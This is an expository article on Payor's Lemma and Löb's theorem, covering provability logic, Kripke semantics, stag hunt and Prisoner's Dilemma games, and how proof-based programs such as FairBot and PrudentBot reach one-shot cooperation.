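# Payor's Lemma and the modal logic of cooperation on a shared hoped-for outcome

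## What is the coordination problem, and what logic is needed to state it?

Payor's Lemma, named after James Payor, is a short theorem of modal logic, the branch of logic that adds operators such as "it is necessary that" or "it is provable that" to ordinary reasoning. Critch (2023), in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, used it to show how a group of agents can arrive at cooperation by proof alone. Researchers in agent foundations, the theoretical study of idealised reasoners and decision-makers, have proposed it as an alternative to Löb's theorem, a 1955 result previously used for the same purpose. According to LessWrong's wiki entry *Payor's Lemma*, they proposed it because it is simpler and may extend to agents who are uncertain, for whom Löb's theorem does not work.

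Both results address an everyday coordination problem. Three neighbours, Ana, Ben and Carla, want to repair a footbridge, which needs money from all of them. Each will pay if, and only if, the other two pay. They decide separately on the same evening, without seeing whether the others have committed. They also have no assurance contract, under which someone would hold the money until all three had pledged. Let x be the sentence "all three pay". Given what the others did, each neighbour is content with their own choice if x is true, and also if nobody pays. Their willingness to pay is therefore compatible with both outcomes.

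### Two games

Game theorists distinguish two situations where people may fail to reach an outcome they all prefer. The payoffs below come from *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms 2001). Each number is what "you" receive, and the other player faces the same table.

| | Stag hunt: other cooperates | Stag hunt: other does not | Prisoner's Dilemma: other cooperates | Prisoner's Dilemma: other defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
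| You cooperate | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| You do not | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who defects gets 4 rather than 3 against a cooperator, and 2 rather than 1 against a defector. Defection therefore dominates, meaning that it is the better act whatever the other player does. Two players who follow that reasoning get 2 each, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

The stag hunt comes from Rousseau's remark about deer hunters, any of whom might leave his post to chase a passing hare. Neither act dominates, since cooperating is best if the other cooperates (4 against 3) and hunting hare is best if the other hunts hare (3 against 0). Both cooperating and both hunting hare are therefore Nash equilibria, meaning that no player gains by changing course alone. Skyrms (2009), in *Evolution and the Social Contract*, illustrates this with two men in a rowboat who want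 to reach a hot dinner across the lake. If each has a pair of oars, each will row whatever the other does, and cooperation is easy. If they sit side by side with one oar each, the game is a stag hunt, because a man who rows alone only turns the boat in circles.

The footbridge is a stag hunt for three, and its difficulty is trust. With the payoffs above, a player who thinks the other is equally likely to hunt stag or hare expects 2 from the stag and 3 from the hare, so the hare is the safer choice. Hunting stag has the higher expected payoff only if the chance that the other player does so exceeds three in four. If Ana has the same payoffs, needs both Ben and Carla, and treats their choices as independent, she must be about 87 per cent sure of each. Hume doubted that a thousand people could ever agree to drain a meadow together; by the same arithmetic, each would have to be about 99.97 per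 cent sure of every other. Skyrms adds that game theory, as usually conceived, does not help explain how hare hunters might come to change their beliefs about one another.

Repetition is the usual remedy for the Prisoner's Dilemma, since a defector can then expect retaliation. Suppose that after each round there is a 0.6 chance of another, and that the players choose between always defecting and "Trigger", which cooperates until the other side defects. Skyrms calculates that two Trigger players get 7.5 each and two constant defectors get 5 each, while a Trigger player who meets a constant defector gets 4 and the defector gets 7. This is a stag hunt again, so repetition turns the conflict of interest into the problem of trust, which the players still have to solve. The neighbours have no earlier or later rounds, so any confidence they have in one another must come from something other than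 repetition.

### Players that can read each other

Another source is direct knowledge of how the other player decides. In the 1980s the game theorist Ken Binmore considered players who are Turing machines (idealised computer programs) and exchange their code before the game starts. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) takes up this setting. Each player is a program that receives the other's source code as input and returns either C (cooperate) or D (defect). The programs play once and send no messages, so each can base its choice only on the other's code.

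An obvious rule for such a program is "cooperate if the other one does", and the obvious way to check is to run the other program. If both programs do this, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on, so neither ever returns an answer.

Instead of running the programs, one might treat the two rules as conditions that the outcome must meet. Write P for "I cooperate", Q for "my opponent cooperates" and ↔ for "exactly when". Both rules then reduce to P↔Q, which is true if both cooperate and also if both defect. The neighbours' rules have the same problem. Ana pays exactly when Ben and Carla both pay, and the same goes for the other two. Of the eight combinations of paying and not paying, two satisfy all three conditions: everybody pays, or nobody does. Other pairs of rules have no solution at all. If my program does what yours does and yours does the opposite of mine, no pair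 of actions fits. Barasz and colleagues criticise an earlier proposal to look for "fixed points" of such strategies because there may be several or none, so the method does not tell a program what to return.

Their proposal, a program called FairBot, changes the condition from "if the other one does" to "if I can prove that the other one does". FairBot can search for a proof by examining the opponent's code without running it. The change also breaks the symmetry between the two answers, because FairBot needs a proof to cooperate and otherwise defects. It is less obvious whether the proof exists, since each program's action depends on what is provable about the other. Settling this requires a language in which the sentences to be proved can themselves contain "is provable".

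### ⊢ and □

A proof system consists of axioms and rules of inference. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule, and the last sentence is the one proved. The standard example is Peano Arithmetic (PA), an axiom system for the whole numbers with addition, multiplication and mathematical induction. Provability is always relative to some system, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* points out, and here the system is PA unless stated otherwise. Logicians write ⊢ x for "the system proves x", which is a statement about the system made from outside it.

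PA can also express facts about its own proofs. Kurt Gödel's method gives every sentence and every proof a code number. A computation can check whether the number n codes a proof of the sentence with number m, and PA has a formula for this relation. "Some number codes a proof of x" is therefore a sentence of arithmetic, abbreviated □x. So ⊢ x means that PA proves x, while □x is itself a sentence that PA may or may not prove. Arithmetic can describe the actions of programs in the same way, so x can stand for "everyone cooperates" as well as for a fact about primes.

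Three principles govern the box. The online textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* credits them to Hilbert and Bernays in 1939 and to Martin Löb, who later simplified them.

- **Necessitation**: if ⊢ x, then ⊢ □x. Given a proof of x, PA can verify by calculation that the proof's code number has the required property, and so proves that such a number exists.
- **Distributivity**: ⊢ □(x→y)→(□x→□y). A proof of "if x then y" and a proof of x, written one after the other with y as an extra last line, make a proof of y.
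- **The iteration principle**: ⊢ □x→□□x. If x is provable, then it is provable that x is provable. To establish this one has to carry out the argument for necessitation inside PA, a task that the textbook puts at "about a dozen pages of tedious tinkering" and leaves out.

Necessitation is a rule that applies only to an x that PA has already proved. It is easy to mistake for the sentence x→□x, which means that x is provable if it is true. That sentence is false for some x. Nearly every proof about cooperation uses a step that combines necessitation with distributivity. If ⊢ x→y, then necessitation gives ⊢ □(x→y), and distributivity gives ⊢ □x→□y. So when y provably follows from x, y is provable if x is.

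### Why "provable, therefore true" is not free

Another principle, □x→x, means that if x is provable, then x is true. We call this the *reliability* of x. PA cannot prove it for every x, even though it seems obvious. Let ⊥ stand for a contradiction, such as "0 is not equal to 0". Then □⊥→⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥ ("no contradiction is provable"), which is the claim that PA is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that PA, if it is consistent, cannot prove this claim.

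The three principles above, together with Gödel's construction, show why. The construction gives a sentence G that PA proves equivalent to its own unprovability, G↔¬□G. Hence PA proves G→(□G→⊥). Necessitation and distributivity give □G→(□□G→□⊥), and since □G→□□G, it follows that □G→□⊥. The contrapositive is ¬□⊥→¬□G. If PA proved ¬□⊥, it would prove ¬□G and therefore G. By necessitation it would then also prove □G, contradicting itself.

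Mathematicians ordinarily take PA to be *sound*, meaning that it proves only true sentences, and none of this is a reason to doubt that. An observer who accepts this can infer x from ⊢ x. Barasz and colleagues need this inference when they claim that a program which cooperates only on proof of its opponent's cooperation never cooperates with a defector. If PA could prove false sentences about programs, such a program might find a "proof" that a defector cooperates. But a program that reasons only by proofs in PA cannot make this inference in general. It can use □x→x only for those x for which PA proves □x→x.

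### K, K4 and GL

Modal logicians study the box apart from any particular meaning. The weakest of the usual systems is K, after Saul Kripke. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modal Logic* defines it, K is ordinary propositional logic together with necessitation and distributivity. K4 adds □x→□□x. GL, named after Gödel and Löb, adds one more principle:

□(□x→x)→□x.

In words, if it is provable that x is true whenever x is provable, then x is provable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, Robert Solovay showed in 1976 that a modal formula is a theorem of GL if and only if PA proves every sentence of arithmetic that results from replacing the formula's letters with arithmetic sentences and reading □ as "provable in PA". So any question about PA that can be expressed with letters, boxes and the words "not", "and" and "if" is a question about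 GL, and a mechanical procedure can decide it.

None of the three systems includes □x→x. Logics of necessity and of knowledge do, since what is necessary is the case and what someone knows is true. Adding it to GL would make GL inconsistent. The formula □⊥→⊥ would become a theorem, necessitation would give □(□⊥→⊥), GL's special principle would give □⊥, and ⊥ would follow from □⊥ and □⊥→⊥. The weaker a logic is, the more readings of the box it allows. An agent's beliefs may well satisfy the principles of K without satisfying GL's special principle.

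### Worlds and arrows

Kripke's semantics helps show what these principles require. A *Kripke frame* is a set of possible worlds with arrows between them, where an arrow from one world to another means that the second is visible from the first. A model consists of a frame and a specification of which basic sentences are true at each world. "Not", "and" and "if" have their usual meanings within each world, while □x is true at a world if x is true at every world visible from it. For provability, the visible worlds can be thought of as the situations that the proof system cannot rule out.

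Take three worlds, with arrows from w1 to w2, from w2 to w3, and from w1 to w3. Let x be true only at w3.

| World | Sees | x | □x | □x→x | □(□x→x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | w2, w3 | false | false | true | false |
| w2 | w3 | false | true | false | true |
| w3 | nothing | true | true | true | true |

Every boxed sentence is true at w3, even □⊥, because no world is visible from w3 to provide a counterexample. PA cannot rule out a situation in which □⊥ holds, because it cannot prove its own consistency. Only w3 is visible from w2, and x is true at w3, so □x is true at w2 although x is false there. At w2, then, x is provable but untrue, which shows that □x→x is not a theorem of any logic for which this frame is admissible. Both other worlds are visible from w1. Since x fails at w2, □x is false at w1, and the conditional □x→x is true there because its "if" part is false. The reliability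 of x is still not provable at w1, because □x→x fails at w2, which is visible from w1.

Each of the three logics corresponds to a class of frames. The theorems of K are the formulas true at every world of every model, however the arrows run. For K4 the arrows must be transitive, meaning that any world visible in two steps is also visible in one. Without transitivity, the iteration principle can fail. If we delete the arrow from w1 to w3 and make x true at w2 and false at w3, then □x is true at w1, where only w2 is visible, but □x is false at w2, so □□x is false at w1. For GL the arrows must be transitive and must not form endless chains. The three-world frame above meets both conditions.

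GL's ban on endless chains excludes, among other things, a world with an arrow to itself, which K and K4 allow. Suppose a model has only one such world, and x is false there. Then □x is false, so □x→x is true. Since the world's only arrow leads back to itself, □(□x→x) is also true. GL's principle would then require □x, which is false. In the same model, x↔□x is true although x is false. If x is "all three neighbours pay", the model describes an evening on which they pay exactly when it is provable that they do, and nobody pays.

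### The two theorems

Löb's theorem concerns sentences whose reliability PA can prove:

**Löb's theorem.** If ⊢ □x→x, then ⊢ x.

PA proves "if x is provable, then x is true" only for sentences x that it also proves. GL's special principle is this theorem stated inside the system.

Payor's Lemma has a different hypothesis and the same conclusion:

**Payor's Lemma.** If ⊢ □(□x→x)→x, then ⊢ x.

*Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (Critch, 2023) takes x to be "everyone in the group cooperates" and calls □x→x the group's trustworthiness, meaning that if the group verifies that it will cooperate, it does cooperate. The formula □(□x→x) means that the group has verified its own trustworthiness, a condition we can call *trust*. The lemma's hypothesis is that we can prove that if the group has this trust in itself, it cooperates. Its conclusion is that we can prove that the group cooperates.

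## How do programs cooperate by way of Löb's theorem?

The earliest programs designed to cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma compared each other's code rather than proving anything about each other. In *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Howard (1988) imagined a tournament in which every program receives its opponent's text before each game. His own entry, MIRROR, cooperates if that text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2 points and mutual defection gives each 1, while a lone defector gets 3 and the cooperator 0. If five copies of MIRROR and five constant defectors all play one another once, each defector scores 1 in each of its nine games, for a total of 9. Each MIRROR scores 2 against each of the four other copies and 1 against each of the five defectors, for a total of 13.

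A program cannot store a complete copy of itself for comparison, because the copy would need to contain another copy, and so on. Howard's program consists of instructions followed by the same instructions in quotation marks, and it checks whether the opponent's text has exactly this form. He printed a working version in BASIC. Just before publication, he learned that R. P. McAfee had independently reached the same result in an unpublished 1984 article.

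In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) turned the idea into a general concept of game theory. A *program equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium of the larger game in which the players choose programs to submit. Two copies of the copy-comparing program, now usually called CliqueBot, form a program equilibrium because, with the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs given earlier, they get 3 each, while a player who submits anything else meets defection and gets at most 2.

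The same device supports many other outcomes. Tennenholtz proved that the players' programs can sustain any combination of strategies, including random ones, that gives each player at least the payoff the others could hold that player to. The programs carry out the combination if they all match, and punish any player whose program differs. The game theorist Caspar Oesterheld gave an example in his interview with Filan, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*. One player always cooperates and the other cooperates 60 per cent of the time. With the payoffs used here, they average 2.2 and 3.4 respectively, and the first player still has no reason to deviate, since mutual defection would give 2. Two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium. The concept therefore shows that cooperation can be stable, but does not explain why programs would arrive at it.

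### Why matching code is fragile

CliqueBot checks whether its opponent's source code is identical to its own. Howard pointed out that anyone could add a few spaces to one line of his program and obtain a different program that also recognises itself. The two would then defect against each other, and a population of such programs would divide into camps separated by trivial differences. Oesterheld gives the example of two programmers with the same plan, one of whom writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" while the other writes "if the programs are different, defect, otherwise cooperate". LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues note in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* that the founders' own programs would have defected against each other, because Howard wrote in BASIC and McAfee used a formula of recursion theory.

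Players who want to use CliqueBot must therefore agree on an exact text before the game. A programmer could add a list of other acceptable texts, but would have to anticipate every suitable partner. A better test would depend on what the opponent does. Running the opponent to find out leads to the endless regress described earlier, although Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, study programs that work by running their opponents. FairBot instead looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates, and Löb's theorem determines whether it finds one.

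### Proof of Löb's theorem

Suppose that PA proves □x→x for some sentence x. To show that PA also proves x, we need an auxiliary sentence ψ that PA proves equivalent to □ψ→x, the claim that if ψ is provable, then x is true. The construction that produced Gödel's sentence G also produces ψ, because for any property of code numbers that arithmetic can express, it gives a sentence equivalent to the claim that the sentence's own code number has that property. If x is the contradiction ⊥, then □ψ→x is ¬□ψ, and ψ is G.

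| Line | PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ψ↔(□ψ→x) | Gödel's construction |
| 2 | ψ→(□ψ→x) | one direction of line 1 |
| 3 | □(ψ→(□ψ→x)) | **necessitation**, from line 2 |
| 4 | □ψ→□(□ψ→x) | **distributivity**, from line 3 |
| 5 | □(□ψ→x)→(□□ψ→□x) | **distributivity** |
| 6 | □ψ→(□□ψ→□x) | lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □ψ→□□ψ | **iteration principle** |
| 8 | □ψ→□x | lines 6 and 7 |
| 9 | □x→x | the hypothesis of the theorem |
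| 10 | □ψ→x | lines 8 and 9 |
| 11 | ψ | lines 1 and 10 |
| 12 | □ψ | **necessitation**, from line 11 |
| 13 | x | lines 10 and 12 |

The first eight lines hold for every sentence x, true or false. They show that a proof of ψ would yield a proof of x. The proof uses the hypothesis only at line 9, to go from "x is provable" to "x is true". Line 10 is the conditional that ψ is equivalent to, so PA proves ψ. PA therefore also proves that ψ is provable, which is the "if" part of line 10, and x follows.

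### Two FairBots

FairBot cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it. Suppose two programmers independently write a FairBot, perhaps in different languages. With P for "the first cooperates" and Q for "the second cooperates", their rules are

P↔□Q and Q↔□P.

PA proves both equivalences because they follow from the programs' code. Building on an unpublished proof by Vladimir Slepnev for FairBot against itself, Barasz and colleagues then argue as follows.

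1. A proof of "P and Q" yields a proof of P and a proof of Q. Formally, ⊢ (P∧Q)→P, so necessitation and distributivity give ⊢ □(P∧Q)→□P. In the same way, ⊢ □(P∧Q)→□Q.
2. If Q is provable, the first program cooperates, and if P is provable, the second does. That is, ⊢ □Q→P and ⊢ □P→Q.
3. Combining these, ⊢ □(P∧Q)→(P∧Q).
4. Löb's theorem, with P∧Q as x, gives ⊢ P∧Q.

PA therefore proves that both programs cooperate. The first FairBot finds a proof of Q and the second finds a proof of P, so both cooperate.

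Each program searches through the possible proofs in PA, and whether one of them ends in Q is a fact of arithmetic that does not depend on how far the other program has got. Neither program has to wait for the other to finish, so there is no regress. The definition ignores time, since a program that finds no proof would search for ever, and Barasz and colleagues count the absence of a proof as defection. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) shows that two FairBots with a limit on proof length also cooperate if the limit is large enough.

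The worlds and arrows of Kripke's semantics show why mutual defection, which the simpler rule P↔Q allowed, is now ruled out. At a world from which no other is visible, □P and □Q are both true, so both programs cooperate. At a world from which only such worlds are visible, P and Q are true at every visible world, so □P and □Q are true and both programs cooperate there too. Since GL forbids endless chains of arrows, repeating this step shows that both programs cooperate at every world. Only a frame that GL excludes, such as the single world with an arrow to itself, would permit mutual defection.

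The argument doesn't depend on cooperation being good, because the two actions are only labels, as Oesterheld points out in the interview. If each program defects exactly when it can prove that the other defects, the same four steps prove that both defect. Filan compares the construction to a self-fulfilling prophecy, which must be chosen with care. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) also shows what happens when FairBot meets a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof of defection. If both have equal limits on proof length, FairBot defects and the other program cooperates. So it matters that FairBot defects unless it finds a proof that the other program cooperates.

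### Why nobody can exploit FairBot

A program is *unexploitable* if it never cooperates while its opponent defects. FairBot is unexploitable if PA is sound, because it cooperates only when PA proves that its opponent cooperates.

A FairBot whose proof system is consistent can still cooperate with an opponent that defects. For example, PA plus the axiom □⊥, the false claim that PA proves a contradiction, is consistent if PA is, by Gödel's second theorem. Suppose a FairBot that uses this system plays against an opponent that cooperates exactly when PA proves a contradiction. The system proves that the opponent cooperates, so FairBot cooperates, but the opponent defects.

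The cooperation result is less sensitive to such differences. Barasz and colleagues observe that a FairBot using this unsound system still reaches mutual cooperation with a FairBot using PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, even though the two systems contradict each other. Both systems contain PA, so both can reproduce PA's proof that the programs cooperate. To cooperate, the programs need valid arguments in common, whereas safety against every opponent requires a system that makes no false claims about what programs do.

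A pair of FairBots is also a program equilibrium. If one player switches to another program, the remaining FairBot still never cooperates with a defector, so the new program can get 3 if both cooperate, or at most 2 if FairBot defects, but never the 4 that goes to a lone defector.

### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, the program that always cooperates, because PA easily proves that CooperateBot cooperates. In a Prisoner's Dilemma this costs a point, as FairBot gets 3 where it could have had 4 without any risk of retaliation. Barasz and colleagues therefore propose a second program, PrudentBot, which cooperates exactly when both of these conditions hold:

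- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, the program that always defects.

PA+1 is PA with the extra axiom ¬□⊥, which states that PA is consistent. The test against DefectBot distinguishes opponents whose cooperation depends on how others act from those that cooperate regardless. CooperateBot fails the test because it cooperates with DefectBot too. FairBot passes, but only because the test uses PA+1. FairBot cooperates with DefectBot exactly when PA proves that DefectBot cooperates. PA already proves that DefectBot defects, so a proof that it cooperates would make PA inconsistent. PA therefore proves that "FairBot defects against DefectBot" is equivalent to ¬□⊥. PA+1 can prove that FairBot defects because ¬□⊥ is one of its axioms, but PA cannot prove it if PA is consistent.

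Every proof in PA+1 can be rewritten as a proof in PA that starts from the assumption ¬□⊥. With R for "the opponent cooperates with DefectBot", PrudentBot's rule is therefore

P↔(□Q∧□(¬□⊥→¬R)).

If the opponent is FairBot, PA proves R↔□⊥, so the second part becomes □(¬□⊥→¬□⊥). PA proves this because the formula inside the box is a tautology. This leaves P↔□Q, and FairBot's rule is Q↔□P, so the argument for two FairBots applies unchanged. The result is the same against another PrudentBot, because it too cooperates with DefectBot only if PA proves a contradiction.

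If PrudentBot used PA for both tests, it would need a proof in PA that its copy defects against DefectBot. Such a proof would amount to a proof of PA's consistency, so the two copies would defect against each other. The DefectBot test can safely use a system stronger than PA+1, one that also assumes the consistency of PA+1 and perhaps of further systems built in the same way. More opponents can then pass that test, and the other test still ensures that PrudentBot never cooperates with a defector.

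### All the matches

The following table, worked out from the definitions, gives the row program's action first and the column program's second. The last column gives the row program's total payoff over the four matches, with 3 for mutual cooperation, 2 for mutual defection, 4 for defecting alone and 1 for cooperating alone.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
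| **CooperateBot** | C, C | C, D | C, C | C, D | 8 |
| **DefectBot** | D, C | D, D | D, D | D, D | 10 |
| **FairBot** | C, C | D, D | C, C | C, C | 11 |
| **PrudentBot** | D, C | D, D | C, C | C, C | 12 |

CooperateBot is the only program here that cooperates with a defector. FairBot and PrudentBot differ only in how they treat CooperateBot, which accounts for PrudentBot's extra point. The totals depend on which programs are included, and without CooperateBot, FairBot and PrudentBot would tie.

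PA can prove all of the cooperation in the table, but not all of the defection. FairBot defects against DefectBot only if PA is consistent, and PA+1 is the first system in the series that can prove this defection. Proving that PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot requires the next system, which also assumes that PA+1 is consistent, because PrudentBot would cooperate if PA+1 proved the false statement that CooperateBot defects against DefectBot.

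Whether PrudentBot is right to exploit CooperateBot is disputed, since one might see FairBot's generosity towards a trusting partner as a merit. Barasz and colleagues reply with a deliberately silly example. A person with a cold would prefer to stay at home and infect nobody. The virus "could" mutate and put its host in hospital, but almost certainly will not. Their payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma, with the virus as CooperateBot, yet nobody thinks the person should go out and spread the virus for its sake. The example works because the virus does not respond to predictions about its host and nobody cares about its welfare. If the person did care about the opponent, the payoffs would change and the game might no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma. The case for PrudentBot therefore depends on the payoffs already including everything the player cares about.

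### What a modal agent can and cannot do

FairBot and PrudentBot belong to a class of programs that Barasz and colleagues call *modal agents*. A modal agent's action depends only on what is provable about the opponent's actions, either towards the agent itself or towards a fixed list of simpler modal agents. Its rule is a formula in which every mention of those actions is inside a box. Such rules avoid the fixed-point problem that rules like P↔Q have. For any two modal agents, GL determines exactly one solution, and a computer can find it by working upwards through the worlds of a Kripke frame. Two of the researchers wrote a program that does this and used it to check their results. Duclaux and colleagues report that Berns (2026) has formalised modal agents in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof.

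If PA proves that two opponents behave the same way towards everyone, a modal agent treats them the same way. CliqueBot is therefore not a modal agent, because it cooperates with its exact copy but not with a rewritten version that behaves the same way.

PrudentBot checks how its opponent acts towards a third program, DefectBot. The researchers prove that any modal agent that cooperates with FairBot and exploits CooperateBot must make some check of this kind. Suppose that a modal agent X consults no third program and that PA proves X cooperates with FairBot. By necessitation, PA also proves that this is provable. That is FairBot's condition for cooperating, so PA proves that FairBot cooperates with X. PA also proves that CooperateBot cooperates with X. Since X's action depends only on what is provable about its opponent's action towards X, X must treat FairBot and CooperateBot the same way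 and cooperate with both.

Barasz and colleagues found several obstacles to any useful account of which modal agent is best. Some opponents reward or punish a program for choices that have nothing to do with the game at hand. TrollBot, for example, cooperates with a program exactly when PA proves that the program cooperates with DefectBot. CooperateBot gets 3 against TrollBot, while FairBot and PrudentBot get 2. In general, if two modal agents behave differently towards even one modal agent, there is another that cooperates with the first and defects against the second. No modal agent can therefore do at least as well as every rival against every opponent.

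Modal agents also cannot expose all of one another's weaknesses. JustBot cooperates with any agent that PA proves will cooperate with FairBot. An opponent that cooperates only with FairBot's exact text and defects against everyone else can therefore exploit JustBot. No modal agent can exploit JustBot this way, because JustBot and FairBot behave identically and modal agents have to treat them alike. A contest among only modal agents would therefore rate JustBot as highly as FairBot.

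A given agent also cannot recognise some willing partners. Barasz and colleagues define a series of programs, WaitFairBot, numbered by K. Each looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates, and may use the consistency assumptions of the first K systems after PA. Each also cooperates only if the strongest system it uses is consistent. FairBot never cooperates with any of them, because it would need a proof in PA that WaitFairBot cooperates, and from that proof PA could derive its own consistency. A program that searches in a stronger system can cooperate with WaitFairBot for small K, but fails in the same way when K is larger. Barasz and colleagues state that every modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails in this way for large enough K, but they omit the general proof to save space.

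Asked whether their results imply that sufficiently rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, they answer "no, not yet", because the setting assumes that agents can exchange source code with perfect reliability and carry out computations that may be intractable.

### A proof that is hard to follow as a player

The proof of cooperation is short and a computer can check it, but many who know it find it unsatisfying. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, calls the theorem "deeply surprising", because the question of whether two FairBots could provably cooperate seems to offer no starting point for a proof. Oesterheld finds Löb's theorem easy to prove once the steps are written down, but hard to explain intuitively.

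In the thirteen lines above, let x be "both programs cooperate". The programs' rules enter only at line 9, and the earlier lines would be the same if x were a sentence about prime numbers. The difficulty is that the argument starts from ψ, a sentence equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then both programs cooperate". No player has a reason to think of ψ when deciding what to do, and ψ doesn't describe anything a player might know about the other, such as a willingness to cooperate under some condition. FairBot doesn't need such a reason, because it finds the proof by going through all possible proofs. But a person in the position of Ana, Ben or Carla, who wants to reason from "each of us will pay if the others do" to "we will all pay", learns from the proof that the conclusion holds, but not how to reach it themselves.

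## What does Payor's Lemma say, and when does it say anything?

Before Payor's Lemma appeared, Critch conjectured that the auxiliary sentence ψ is unnecessary. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022), he, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell proposed looking for a proof of Löb's theorem that refers to itself as a whole and so does not need ψ. They thought such a proof would suggest an argument for one-shot cooperation that two institutions could follow. In *A proof of inner Löb's theorem*, James Payor gives his own variant of the standard proof but leaves out how to build the auxiliary sentence, because he does not understand the details well enough to explain them.

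Payor's Lemma does not settle the conjecture, since its hypothesis differs from that of Löb's theorem, but it reaches the same conclusion without ψ. Critch published it on 5 February 2023, according to LessWrong. The lemma originally assumed that x is provably equivalent to □(□x→x). Critch then noticed that the proof uses only the implication from □(□x→x) to x, and restated the lemma accordingly:

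If ⊢ □(□x→x)→x, then ⊢ x.

### The proof in six lines

Let x again be "all three neighbours pay". The neighbours are *reliable* if □x→x is true, meaning they all pay whenever it is provable that they will. The last column of the table adapts the sentences from Critch's *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*.

| Line | The system proves | Reason | In words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x→(□x→x) | tautology | If they all pay, they are reliable. |
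| 2 | □x→□(□x→x) | **necessitation** and **distributivity**, from line 1 | If they provably all pay, they are provably reliable. |
| 3 | □(□x→x)→x | the hypothesis of the lemma | If they are provably reliable, they all pay. |
| 4 | □x→x | lines 2 and 3 | They are reliable. |
| 5 | □(□x→x) | **necessitation**, from line 4 | They are provably reliable. |
| 6 | x | lines 3 and 5 | They all pay. |

Line 1 is true because a conditional holds whenever its "then" part does. Line 3 assumes only what the neighbours would do if they trusted themselves to be reliable, not that they have this trust or are reliable. The proof then shows that they are reliable, so they can trust themselves to be, and they act on that trust.

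Every sentence in the table is about x. The proof needs no auxiliary sentence and never uses the iteration principle □x→□□x. It has six lines, while the proof of Löb's theorem in the previous section has thirteen. Critch estimates that a proof of group cooperation using the lemma is about a third as long as one that includes a proof of Löb's theorem.

The proof also doesn't use the reverse implication, x→□(□x→x), which would mean that the neighbours pay *only* if they are provably reliable. This condition affects whether a defector could take advantage of them.

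Payor's starting idea was a way for a player to break the regress. The player considers what the opponent is thinking, but assumes that whenever the opponent checks whether the player cooperates, the answer is yes. This leads to a slightly different proof of the lemma in its original form, where x is provably equivalent to □(□x→x). If we replace the last x inside the box with its equivalent, x is also equivalent to □(□x→□(□x→x)). The sentence inside the outer box is line 2 of the table, which holds for every x. Necessitation therefore proves the whole formula, and x follows after only one replacement.

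### Two steps through a Kripke model

Kripke semantics gives another short proof. Suppose x↔□(□x→x) is true at every world of some model, but x is false at a world u.

1. Since x is false at u, □(□x→x) is false there too. Some world v, visible from u, must therefore make □x→x false, which means that □x is true at v and x is false at v.
2. Since x is false at v, the same reasoning applies again. Some world w, visible from v, must have □x true and x false.
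3. But □x is true at v, so x is true at every world visible from v, including w. This is a contradiction.

So x is true at every world. The argument uses the equivalence only to conclude that □(□x→x) is false wherever x is false. That is the contrapositive of □(□x→x)→x, so here too the forward implication is enough. The argument works even if the arrows are not transitive or form endless chains.

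The simpler condition x↔□x, which describes a FairBot playing against its own copy, behaves differently. If x is false at u, then □x is false at u, so x is false at some world v visible from u. By the same reasoning, x is false at some world visible from v, and so on. No number of these steps produces a contradiction, so only GL's ban on endless chains of arrows rules out x being false at u, as in the earlier argument for two FairBots.

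*Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, a forum post from March 2026, measures the complexity of the reasoning by the depth of the contradiction. Its author counts two worlds for a cooperation proof in Payor's style and four for one that uses Löb's theorem and its auxiliary sentence. Two "feels like the right depth" to the author, who interprets the first step as imagining the opponent and the second as imagining the opponent imagining oneself. This is a judgement about which model of reasoning is natural, and the number four depends on the choice of proof. But the lemma does allow a player to stop after two steps without knowing how far the chain of worlds extends.

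The difference is easiest to see in a model with one world whose only arrow leads back to itself. There, □y is true exactly when y is true, so every box can be deleted.

| Condition | With the boxes deleted | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| x↔□x | x↔x | x true or x false |
| x↔□(□x→x) | x↔(x→x) | only x true |

The first condition is compatible with nobody paying. Under the second, all three neighbours must pay, since x→x is a tautology.

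### Less logic, but a stronger hypothesis

The six-line proof uses only the principles of K, so if we add □(□x→x)→x to K as an axiom about some particular x, we can derive x. Yudhister Kumar points out in *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* that the proof also works in K4, GL and every other normal modal logic (a logic that contains K and keeps its rules).

In *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?*, the agent-foundations researcher Abram Demski observes that the proof doesn't even need K, only a weaker form of distributivity: if ⊢ x→y, then ⊢ □x→□y. This matters for agents whose beliefs are probabilities, because they can be nearly sure of x→y and of x without being nearly sure of y.

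K does not support Löb's theorem in the same way. Suppose we add □x→x to K as an axiom about a particular x. If x is false in the single-world model above, □x is also false, so the new axiom is true there. The rules of K are sound for Kripke models, meaning that they never lead from sentences that are true throughout a model to one that is not. The textbook chapter *Models and Proofs* proves this for a version of K that uses tree-shaped proofs. Since x is false in the model, x cannot be derived in K even with the new axiom. The same argument works for K4, because a single arrow from a world to itself is transitive.

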